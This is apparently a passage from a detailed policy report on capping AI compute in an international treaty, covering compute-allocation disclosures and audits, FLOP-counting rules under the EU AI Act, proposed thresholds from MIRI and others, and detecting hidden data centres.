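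Verification is much harder here because research consists of many kinds of work, and a developer could label some of it as something else. As a rule of thumb, felipecalerof suggests counting any computation the company controls, or any AI service it buys, if the output benefits its research. As a rough check, inspectors can subtract the computation that serves customers from the company's total, but this fails if the company calls its research "inference". felipecalerof therefore adds a cap on single runs as a backstop, since a huge training run is harder to disguise than a collection of experiments.

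A company might also split itself in two to get two allowances, so the rule has to count related companies together. In a treaty, the parties may have to apply the limit to each country's total. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments will be involved in major AI projects, and a government whose laboratory had reached the limit could open another under a different ministry.

The same percentage cap is also stricter for some developers than for others. A leading developer has to try many ideas to find out which work. According to Epoch AI, a follower should be able to learn much of this from the leaders and skip the costly experiments. A 20% cap on both would therefore hurt the leader more, and the country with the leading laboratories would probably notice this before signing.

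### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Two proposals from November 2026 set out how such a cap could work. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) asks AI companies to report regularly how they divide their compute between purposes such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check the reports, ideally with government support. Lifland calls this VCAD and sees it as the first step towards "pacing", which means delaying when AI reaches a given level of capability.

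Lifland claims that nearly every restriction on AI development needs VCAD, unless it is as drastic as switching off the chips. The argument is that a company could do forbidden work either on chips the auditors can see, by lying about what the work is for, or on chips the auditors don't know about. Auditors therefore have to confirm that the visible chips did the declared work and that there are no hidden ones.

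This applies even to rules that never mention compute. Suppose a company must wait six months before its own staff may use a new model. Auditors must check that no internal job is running the model, which requires distinguishing internal jobs from customers' jobs. They must also check that no friendly customer is using the released model for AI research and passing the results back, and that the company is not using a competitor's model for the same purpose. If any chips are unaccounted for, none of these checks is conclusive.

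Even a rule that requires only a safeguard, such as close monitoring of AI agents, may still need checks on data centres and chips. The agreement has to say what happens to a company without the safeguard. If the company must stop training large models, someone has to check that none of its data centres is training them. A company might also switch the safeguard off on hidden chips.

"Nearly every" is fair for rules about what happens inside a company, but anyone can check a ban on releasing a model, or a duty to publish test results, without an inventory of chips. Lifland gives the post only a "medium" confidence rating. Even so, a limit on research cannot replace a count of chips, because an auditor cannot check a limit of twenty per cent without knowing the total.

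Lifland also prefers limits on research to limits on training runs because delaying runs alone would let unused improvements in software build up.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the procedure, which has four steps.

1. **Logging.** The company records every job in a database, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip and the time. Each job falls into one of four types: research and development, inference for customers, internal inference, or monitoring. A research job also needs its owner, code and data, and a link to any AI agents it started. An inference job needs the user's account, the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output will feed into training. The log includes a transcript unless the user has a contract that forbids the company to keep one.
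2. **Sorting.** The company converts all its chips into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human staff then sort the jobs into "capabilities" work and everything else. The company also estimates how much of its hardware was idle, including spares, broken machines and racks not yet in use.
3. **Disclosure.** Every two weeks, for example, the company publishes the totals, its method, its conversion ratios and an estimate of the error. It also describes perhaps 30 of its non-capabilities projects, which it picks at random, with larger projects more likely to come up.
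4. **Verification.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure allocates 64% of compute to capabilities research, 19% to serving customers, 2% to customer requests that later feed into training, 4% to classifiers that look for misuse and 4% to other research, with 7% idle. They put the capabilities share without pacing at 66%, which appears to include the 2% for requests that feed into training. In their example of a paced company, capabilities research falls to 20% and service to customers rises to 51%.

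The limit depends on how capabilities research is distinguished from other work. Dean and Larsen define it broadly, as any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes experimenting on algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training better models, and any internal inference that helps with these. They admit that the definition is imprecise and that there are many edge cases, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as a company cannot use its "non-capabilities" compute to make large gains in capability.

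The broad line closes an obvious loophole, but it also counts safety experiments that happen to improve the model against the same allowance as experiments that only improve the model. A company with a tight allowance would be tempted to drop the safety experiments first.

### How far to trust the disclosures

Dean and Larsen claim that auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. This estimate does not come from a trial, and it assumes auditing measures beyond the basic procedure. They say the basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would give companies strong reasons to cheat.

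It also matters what the 6% is a percentage of. If it is 6% of the research total, a company that reports using 20% of its compute for research could really be at about 21%, which hardly matters. If it is 6% of all the company's compute, the company could be at 26%, almost a third more research than the cap allows.

Both proposals are only weeks old, and the most detailed criticism of VCAD so far comes from Dean and Larsen. Lifland thanks Larsen for feedback, so the two posts are not independent support for the idea. Dean and Larsen worry that executives could lie and that staff could cheat without telling them. They also worry that a company could drift over the limit without deliberate deception, by putting doubtful jobs in the convenient category or by having more of its research done on other companies' computers. They want the disclosures to carry legal liability, perhaps as part of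 a company's financial reports, so that the chief executive and the board have a reason to check the numbers.

The random sample would catch careless mislabelling better than careful mislabelling. If a tenth of the compute in the "non-capabilities" pile really went to capabilities work, a sample of 30 projects would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If only 2% did, the chance would fall to 45%, though another sample would be drawn two weeks later. In either case, someone has to recognise the mislabelled project from a description the company wrote. A company could also pass off its own research as the private traffic of a customer who forbids transcripts. Dean and Larsen devote an appendix to compute used by such customers.

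The unit is also open to dispute. Dean and Larsen count chip-hours, whereas felipecalerof would count FLOP because chip-hours are easier to game. A company that raised the utilisation of its research chips from 30% to 50% would get two-thirds more computation from the same chip-hours. But chip-hours are much easier to log, and an auditor can compare them with the number of chips in the building.

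A few months earlier, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had doubted that regulators could distinguish safety research from capabilities research, because companies know far more about their own work and most research is probably a mixture. The post, on the same blog as Lifland's, suggests minimums instead of a cap. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes, with few exceptions. Auditors would then mainly check whether the company had published the work. A company that used the 25% to improve its models would be paying for research that its competitors could also use. However, companies would keep their best code out of published research, which could make the safety work less relevant to their actual models. The AI Futures Project would therefore start the safety minimum at about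 5% and adjust the rules before raising it.

All of this assumes that auditors have deep access to a company. Choussat and Khoja would give foreign inspectors the same access. Under their "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would sit in each other's laboratories and read the job logs, code and staff messages, starting with the jobs that use the most compute. They respond to worries about secrecy by arguing that states can already steal most of these secrets. That is partly true, but few governments would hand over secrets that a rival might otherwise have to steal. Starting with the largest jobs also suits a cap on run size better than a cap on research, which may consist of thousands of small jobs.

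The 6% should not be applied to a treaty either. Dean and Larsen write about companies, and a government can do things a company can't. The AI Futures Project mentions physical access to the hardware and interference with the supply chain. It expects that an international version would need new equipment, such as taps on the network cables. That version would also have to deal with "dark compute", chips outside the agreement that nobody monitors.

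### One developer under two caps

A developer with 100,000 H100-equivalents has 876 million chip-hours a year, which at 40% utilisation come to about 1.26 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Suppose it spends 66% of its compute on capabilities research, as in Dean and Larsen's example, and a tenth of that on its final training run, as felipecalerof estimates.

An agreement that caps single runs at 10²⁶ FLOP would not affect this developer, whose final run uses about 58 million chip-hours, or 8.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer could stop serving customers and complete 12 runs just under the limit in one year. The cap only prevents it from putting more than 29 days of its whole capacity into one model.

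A 20% cap on research compute affects the developer immediately. It can use only 20,000 H100-equivalents for research instead of 66,000, and must use the other 46,000 for something else, such as serving more customers. Yet this cap permits a larger model than the first cap does, because the developer could use its whole annual allowance on one training run and reach 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| What the developer wants to do in one year | Run cap of 10²⁶ FLOP | 20% research cap |
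|---|---|---|
| Train one model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Train eight models with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Run small experiments on 66,000 chips | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Let a finished model do AI research on 50,000 chips | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Serve customers with 80,000 chips | Allowed | Allowed |

The accounting period also matters. If the 20% limit applies to every two-week report, the developer can never use more than 20,000 chips for research for long, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes at least 145 days. If the limit applies to the whole year, the developer can use all 100,000 chips for research for 73 days. It could finish the same run in the first 29 days and stay within the limit by using fewer chips for research later in the year. With both caps in force, as felipecalerof recommends, the developer could complete two runs of the maximum size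 in a year and have about half a run's worth of compute left for other research.

A 20% cap would have required Anthropic to cut its 2025 spending on research compute by about two-thirds, to about $1.4 billion. According to Epoch AI, the company spent about $4.1 billion on research compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference, so research took about 60% of the total.

Auditing errors affect the two caps differently. If auditors lose track of 6% of this developer's compute, or 6,000 chips, a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP on those chips would take about 16 months. For a developer with a million chips, the same 6% is 60,000 chips, and the secret run would take 48 days. Growth affects the research cap less in this respect, because the error stays at 6% of the developer's compute.

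The cap copes worse in another respect, because it limits research to a share of the developer's chips, so the permitted amount of research grows with the developer. The developer in this example could again use 66,000 chips for research once it owned 330,000 in total. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If the developer's chip count also tripled each year, it would regain its old research capacity in about 13 months.

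Even the initial cut may slow progress less than it seems to. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute, so a laboratory that gives up a large share loses less ground than one might expect. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and expects restrictions on inputs to reduce American companies' lead, but probably not eliminate it. The smaller loss makes the cap easier for Washington to accept, but a drafter who wants a long delay needs to set a lower percentage or also limit the total number of chips.

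## Writing the counting rule

A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on a training run means little until the parties agree which computation counts as part of the run. Besides the main run, developers test designs on small models, abandon some large runs, use other models to write training examples, and train the model further afterward. Two honest accountants could therefore reach totals for the same project that differ by a factor of two.

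The choice of which training steps to count mattered less when the European Union drafted the AI Act. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training then made up 90% to 99% of training compute, so a count of pre-training alone missed a tenth at most. Developers have since moved a lot of compute into other steps, which the rules often overlook. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found it unclear whether even fine-tuning, the simplest case, counted towards the threshold in the American executive order of 2023.

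### What the European Union counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a much more detailed rule. They do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The guidelines define training compute in two ways. For ordinary general-purpose models, it is the compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. To decide whether a model carries systemic risk, developers must use the broader "cumulative" compute, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

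The cumulative figure includes the main run, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation (using a model to write training examples). If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Reinforcement learning raises the same issue, because the model may learn from only some of its attempts at a task. The guidelines don't mention these attempts by name, but the rule on discarded samples seems to cover them.

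A developer that starts from the parameters of an existing model, or merges several models, must also count the compute used to produce those parameters. This largely closes a gap that Pistillo and Villalobos described, in which a developer enlarges a finished model and continues training it. They estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute.

The European Commission leaves out several other items:

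- synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data
- safety tests and other purely diagnostic work
- research that improves the model only through what people learned from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data
- the training of helper models, such as a reward model that scores attempts during reinforcement learning
- the training of a teacher model used in *distillation*, where a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger one (the teacher)

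The count seems to exclude an abandoned training run unless the developer reuses its parameters. For a distilled model, the developer counts the compute the teacher model used to generate private training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

### Teachers and experiments

Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count more compute. They start with all the compute a project uses, which appears to include abandoned runs and experiments. They would exempt compute used to create open resources that already existed, and compute used only to reduce risks to society. The only earlier public guidance they found was the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large technology companies. They agree with the Forum that developers should be able to use some practical approximations.

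A count of the whole project would include the training of any teacher model the project built. The Commission leaves that training out, which creates a loophole because a developer can move compute from the student model to the teacher.

The loophole is somewhat smaller for a treaty than under the AI Act, which applies to models that companies put on the market. A ban on training above 10²⁶ FLOP would cover the teacher too, even if nobody released it. But a developer could still train a teacher with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a student with another 9 × 10²⁵, so that producing the student would take 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total, almost twice the limit.

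Counting every teacher in full creates a different problem, because new models often learn from older ones and the total grows with each generation. Suppose model A takes 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and models B and C take 3 × 10²⁵ each. A teaches B, and B teaches C. C's total is then 1.1 × 10²⁶, which makes it illegal even though training C itself used less than a third of the limit. If the rule added only the direct teacher's own training to C's, the total would be 6 × 10²⁵. This rule is cruder, but it avoids gradually making modest models illegal.

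Pistillo and Villalobos suggest, as a third option, that regulators assume reusing a model cuts the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, and adjust the count to match. With the full tenfold adjustment, a student model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would count as 1.1 × 10²⁶. They admit that their estimates of the savings come from experiments that were not designed to measure them. Such a multiplier is also a judgement about capability, which inspectors were supposed to avoid by counting compute.

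The exemption for experiments assumes that researchers read the results and decide what to change, a weakness that will probably grow. If AI agents run the experiments and rewrite the training code themselves, humans no longer apply the lessons, and the compute may have to count under the Commission's wording. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) addresses this with a definition that counts every computation that could have changed the model's output. The count traces back through any inputs that AI produced and stops only where a human has significantly changed the input. Nobody could calculate this exactly for a real model, but it is a useful standard for judging simpler rules.

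### Precision and error

Chips can do arithmetic with more or fewer digits. An H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and developers use the lower precision where it does not harm the model. The European Commission counts operations equally at every precision. A treaty should do the same, because if 8-bit operations counted for half as much, developers could double their allowance by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit.

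Inspectors then have to know which format the developer used. For example, 20,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilisation perform about 6.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic and about 1.4 × 10²⁶ in 8-bit. An inspector who assumed 16-bit when the developer used 8-bit could pass an illegal run. The American order covered "integer or floating-point operations", and this wording is worth copying because otherwise a developer could switch part of its training to integer arithmetic and leave that part out of the count.

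A meter on the chip and the Commission's formula can give different counts even when both are used correctly. To save memory, chips sometimes discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. The Commission does not count the repeated work, but a meter would. If the chips repeated the whole forward pass, the meter would show about 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6.

The Commission also accepts any estimation method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. That margin is generous but workable for a duty to notify. Under a ban on runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, however, a developer could report 8 × 10²⁵ in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10²⁶. If the parties kept the 30% margin, they would have to forbid any run estimated above about 7.7 × 10²⁵ to be sure that none exceeded the limit.

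### One project, three totals

Heron is a fictional model with 400 billion parameters. Its developer also trained a larger teacher model, with 800 billion parameters, to generate some of Heron's training data. The table gives each item in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP appears as 100. The narrow count includes only the compute that directly changes Heron's parameters, while the broad count includes all the compute used in the project.

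| Work | Calculation | Narrow count | Commission's count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training on 25 trillion tokens | 6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 2.5 × 10¹³ | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Fine-tuning on 0.5 trillion tokens written by the teacher | 6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹¹ | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Reinforcement learning: learning from 5 trillion tokens of attempts | 6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Reinforcement learning: writing 15 trillion tokens of attempts | 2 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ | – | 12 | 12 |
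| Teacher writes 5 trillion tokens, nine-tenths of them discarded | 2 × 8 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹² | – | 8 | 8 |
| First attempt at main training, abandoned after a quarter | 60 ÷ 4 | – | – | 15 |
| Training the teacher on 10 trillion tokens | 6 × 8 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ | – | – | 48 |
| Small trial runs | Assumed | – | – | 30 |
| **Total** | | **73.2** | **93.2** | **186.2** |
| **Under a limit of 100** | | **Legal** | **Legal** | **Forbidden** |

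The broad total is about two and a half times the narrow one, for the same model on the same chips. Under the Commission's count, Heron is within the limit by 7%, much less than the permitted error of 30%. Adding any one of the last three items to that count would make Heron illegal.

The figure for trial runs is deliberately low. If the treaty counted all the research behind Heron, and the main run took only a tenth of its developer's research compute, in line with felipecalerof's rough estimate, the total would be around 600, six times the limit. A limit chosen for single runs cannot also cover research on that scale. It is better to leave experiments out of the run cap and restrict them, if at all, through a separate cap on research compute. The case for leaving out the abandoned run is weaker, but it can stay out too if inspectors can confirm that nothing from it went into Heron.

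I would count the direct teacher's training whenever the same developer, or a related company or state body, trained that teacher. That puts Heron over the limit, at 141.2.

### When someone else modifies the model

The AI Act does not specify when a company that further trains another company's finished model becomes responsible for the result. Under the European Commission's rule of thumb, the company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original carried systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to carry it too, and the company must notify the Commission.

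Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, points out that the one-third rule applies only to these outside companies. An original developer that continues training is still working on the same model, so it has to add all further training to the cumulative figure, however small the amount.

The Commission made the threshold relative because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. If a company doesn't know how much compute the original model took and can't estimate it, the threshold for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that knew the Commission's total for Heron could use up to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP before becoming the provider, over nine times as much as a company that had to use the fallback threshold.

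California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 used a fixed amount instead. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. They proposed that the American order count fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, because they found a statistically significant performance gain of about 2% at 14.4%. This would have left a gap, since a developer could add 14% to a model of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, reach 1.03 × 10²⁶, and still report 9 × 10²⁵.

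The one-third rule would leave a larger gap in a treaty that capped compute. Another company could add 30% to Heron's compute without becoming its provider, which would bring the total to about 1.2 × 10²⁶. If two more companies each added 30% to what they received, the final model would have been trained with 2.2 times Heron's original compute. The Commission thinks few modifications currently reach a third, and its rule only determines who has to do the paperwork. A cap needs a simpler rule that counts all the compute used to train a model, whoever paid for it.

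### Honest disagreements and loopholes

The parties can resolve some of these ambiguities simply by choosing an answer. They can agree to count every number format equally, leave out repeated calculations, and set a rule for steps a developer repeats after a crash. The exact choice matters little if everyone follows it and the limit accounts for it. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, identifies a need for standard methods and notes that complex model designs make training compute harder to estimate. Engineers from rival countries could probably write most of these standards together without much trouble.

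Clear wording helps less when a rule depends on who did the work or why. Under the exemption for public synthetic data, a developer could generate the data privately, publish it a day before training starts, and leave the compute used to generate it out of its count. Casper and colleagues exempt only open resources that already existed, which is better, but a friendly company could publish the data first. A treaty could limit the exemption to data that an unrelated party published before the project began, but inspectors would still have to find out whether the publisher and the developer were related.

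The exemption for work that reduces risks is also open to abuse, because a developer can describe many kinds of training as safety training. The Commission's exemption for tests is easier to police because a test does not change the model's parameters, so an inspector can compare the files from before and after the test.

Abandoned runs and teacher models are harder to handle because a party can exploit what inspectors don't know about a model's past. It could call a large run a failed experiment and later use its parameters as the starting point for another model. Or one ministry could train a teacher model and pass only its outputs to a laboratory under a different ministry, whose records would be accurate but wouldn't cover the teacher's training.

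One way to reduce these risks is to count everything by default and grant an exemption only if the developer proves that it applies. The Commission already places a similar burden of proof on developers who claim that a model above the threshold lacks high-impact capabilities. Under a treaty with this default, missing records would add to a developer's total.

### Records for a treaty

The European system still depends on what developers report. They estimate the cumulative compute before the main run starts and monitor it afterwards. If they expect to reach the threshold, they send the European Commission a figure with two significant digits and a description of their method.

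Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. The Office has also set up a tool for whistleblowers. These measures may expose a careless or dishonest report, but developers still do the measuring. Ansari found that American and British regulators have also relied on self-reported figures.

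Between rival states, the inspected party's own total is only a claim. Casper and colleagues recommend itemised reports, which at least let an auditor challenge one line at a time. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) suggests that companies could disclose the dates, expected compute, training data and expected capabilities of a leading model before they train it. A treaty would need to turn such disclosures into records that inspectors could check against each other:

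- a declaration before each large run, with its dates, chips, number format, parameters, tokens and expected FLOP
- job logs and power readings from the data centre, preferably from an operator that is independent of the developer
- a family tree of saved models, showing which parameters each one started from and the compute behind them, with cryptographic commitments to the files
- a log of generated data, including what the developer discarded and which model wrote it
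- bills from any outside company whose model supplied training data
- the saved files from abandoned runs, kept for several years

For Heron, the declaration and the power readings would be enough for a rough check of the main run. To check the abandoned run, an inspector would need the family tree and the old files. If the developer claims to have restarted from scratch, the first snapshot of the new run should be an untrained model that predicts text no better than chance, which an inspector could test in minutes.

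The data log is much easier to falsify, because a file of text doesn't show how many other samples the developer threw away. Inspectors would have to compare the log with the chip-hours recorded at the data centre. When a government owns both the laboratory and the data centre, there is no independent operator, so inspectors would need their own meters there.

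## Setting the number

Once the parties know how to count computation, they have to decide how much to allow. A low limit leaves a wider margin of safety because it stops developers well below the scale at which anyone expects a dangerous model. A high limit burdens fewer people and is easier to check, since breaking it takes a large site and a lot of time. Published proposals for a ban set the limit anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range.

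### The numbers on offer

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text of the AI Act as amended up to July 2026, still sets the European Union's threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of models above this threshold must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. The European Commission also uses a much lower number to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Orrick notes that the Commission raised this number from 10²² FLOP in its working paper to 10²³ in the final guidelines.

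California's Senate Bill 53 sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations", counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). Developers of models above it must publish a transparency report with each release and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

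The proposed bans come from people who fear that AI could escape human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP. In that paper, superintelligence means AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as an "initial ceiling" in regulatory proposals, but adds that crossing it triggers "higher scrutiny", which sounds more like a duty than a ban. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the same threshold as a strict limit. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the stricter reading is probably right. The same list gives 10²⁷ FLOP for *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and for Aguirre's *Keep the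 Future Human*.

The table's last column gives a rough cost for a run of each size, scaled from MIRI's estimate that 10²⁴ FLOP costs about a million dollars at 2025 rental prices.

| FLOP | Where the number comes from | What happens above it | Rough cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it | $10,000 |
| 10²³ | EU guidelines | The model usually counts as general-purpose if it can also produce text, or images or video from text | $100,000 |
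| 10²³ | Scher and colleagues | Ban on further training of an existing model | $100,000 |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | Ban | $1 million |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Tests, risk reduction, incident reports | $10 million |
| 10²⁵ | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Licence required | $10 million |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban, as Koopmanschap and Barten read it | $10 million |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | Transparency and incident reports, plus a published safety plan for large companies | $100 million |
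| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Ban | $1 billion |

The two legal thresholds for the largest models were chosen for similar reasons. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that 10²⁵ FLOP was meant to capture the most advanced models, which came from a handful of companies at the time. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, SB 53's author argued that 10²⁶ operations would reach only companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 had included cost explicitly, covering only models that exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs, according to a California Assembly analysis.

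Legislators therefore looked at who was building the largest models and set the threshold just below those models' size. This works for a reporting duty, because a regulator mainly wants the right companies to file reports. It helps a treaty drafter very little with a ban, because a ban requires an estimate of where danger begins. California's legislature acknowledged the difference in the bill's findings, where it warned that smaller companies' models may also pose catastrophic risks in future.

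The two proposals that set the threshold at 10²⁷ FLOP also ban computing clusters above a certain speed, which Koopmanschap and Barten give as 10¹⁹ FLOP/s for Miotti and colleagues and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for Aguirre. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per H100, these limits equal 10,000 and 100,000 chips. Running at full speed, the largest cluster Aguirre allows would take 116 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and the largest Miotti and colleagues allow would take a little over three years. The speed limit gives other governments time to react if someone ignores the ban on large runs.

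### MIRI's case for a low limit

MIRI's draft has the lowest limits, and MIRI has explained them in the most detail. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must first hand over the training code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and they check that the developer uses only methods from an approved list. Even GPT-3, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would have needed this approval.

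Models that existed before the agreement stay legal, whatever their size. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025. Developers have put many of them online for anyone to download, so nobody could stop people using them. To prevent large improvements, the draft forbids using more than 10²³ FLOP to train old models further. It also allows exceptions, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

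MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* starts from the premise that the world should have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk. A limit that is too low would waste "a huge amount of value", and one that is too high would be very dangerous. MIRI admits that nobody knows how high is too high, or how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher.

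Scaling laws don't determine where to set a threshold, because they forecast prediction error, which has no direct meaning outside the training run. A forecaster would have to link that error to test scores, and then link those scores to what the model can do in the world, which is notoriously hard. Scaling laws also assume that methods and data stay the same. MIRI thinks solid predictions might become possible if an agreement had already stopped progress in both.

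Without a forecast, MIRI relies on experience with existing models. Its limit is slightly below the training compute of several models near the leading edge in 2025: about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. MIRI did not consider the leading models dangerous in the relevant sense, so a new model trained with less compute should also be safe, at least if it is trained with the same methods. But MIRI thought the leading models might be close to some dangerous abilities. Companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological weapons, and there were anecdotal reports that AI was speeding up AI development.

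MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. The comparison supports a low limit but not 10²⁴ specifically, since someone more cautious could use it to argue for 10²³. It also leaves out what people would lose by stopping. They would lose less than one might expect from so low a limit, because they would keep the models they already have and mainly miss out on later improvements. Still, a ban that starts at a million dollars of computation would affect universities and medium-sized companies that California's law was designed to leave alone.

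MIRI also allowed for a delay of one or two years before the agreement took effect, by which time better methods would already have made a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable than in 2025. A different aim would lead to a different number. Someone worried about job losses, for example, might want a limit so low that no new model ever outperforms the old ones. MIRI is mainly concerned about superintelligence. It hopes superintelligence is some way beyond current models, but it doesn't know how far, so it recommends staying below them.

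MIRI describes its numbers as gambles. It is betting that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement begins. Inspectors can keep forbidden new methods out of the runs they approve, but not out of unmonitored runs below 10²² FLOP. So MIRI is also betting that 10²² FLOP will not be enough even for someone who has illegally developed better methods. The draft therefore restricts AI research as well as training.

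### The 16-chip rule

To enforce a FLOP limit on a run, inspectors first have to find the chips. MIRI's draft requires any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, have fast links between them or work together on a job. Three ordinary servers in the same building, with eight H100s each, would exceed the capacity limit. The draft also sets a limit of 1,280 gigabytes on the chips' total memory, because Scher and colleagues want to prevent people from spreading a forbidden run over many small groups.

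Each government would have 120 days to find these groups on its territory, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and submit a register with locations and serial numbers. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. The owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do.

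The number 16 comes from the training limits. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone with a small undeclared group of chips could therefore do training that needs no permission, but the forbidden kind would take years. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individual owns that many, and a few old games consoles would not exceed the limit.

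MIRI acknowledges that this rule has a weakness, because clusters of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably fairly easy to find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that finding fewer than 100 would be quite difficult. MIRI accepts that higher limits would be more practical to check, but gave this little weight. Scher and colleagues even consider lowering the limit to eight chips if necessary.

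A rule can be useful even if inspectors can't find every breach. Under MIRI's draft, an undeclared group of 40 chips is illegal whatever it is used for, so inspectors who find one do not have to prove what its owner trained. A whistleblower would only need to know that the chips exist. But a rival government would not know how many such groups it had missed.

### What a verifier can find

The *detection floor* is the smallest undeclared computing facility that a verifier could expect to find. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, put it at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents for a facility that nobody is trying to hide, which would draw about 10 megawatts of electricity. Detection quickly becomes much harder below that size.

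Satellite imagery is the main way to find data centres at this scale, and the main sign is their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but gives off so much heat that it needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, which is unusual for such a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.

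Air-cooled units like those at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets are enough to cool a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling looks like the packaged air conditioning on 43% of American commercial buildings. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures show the same equipment, and aircraft usually need permission to fly over.

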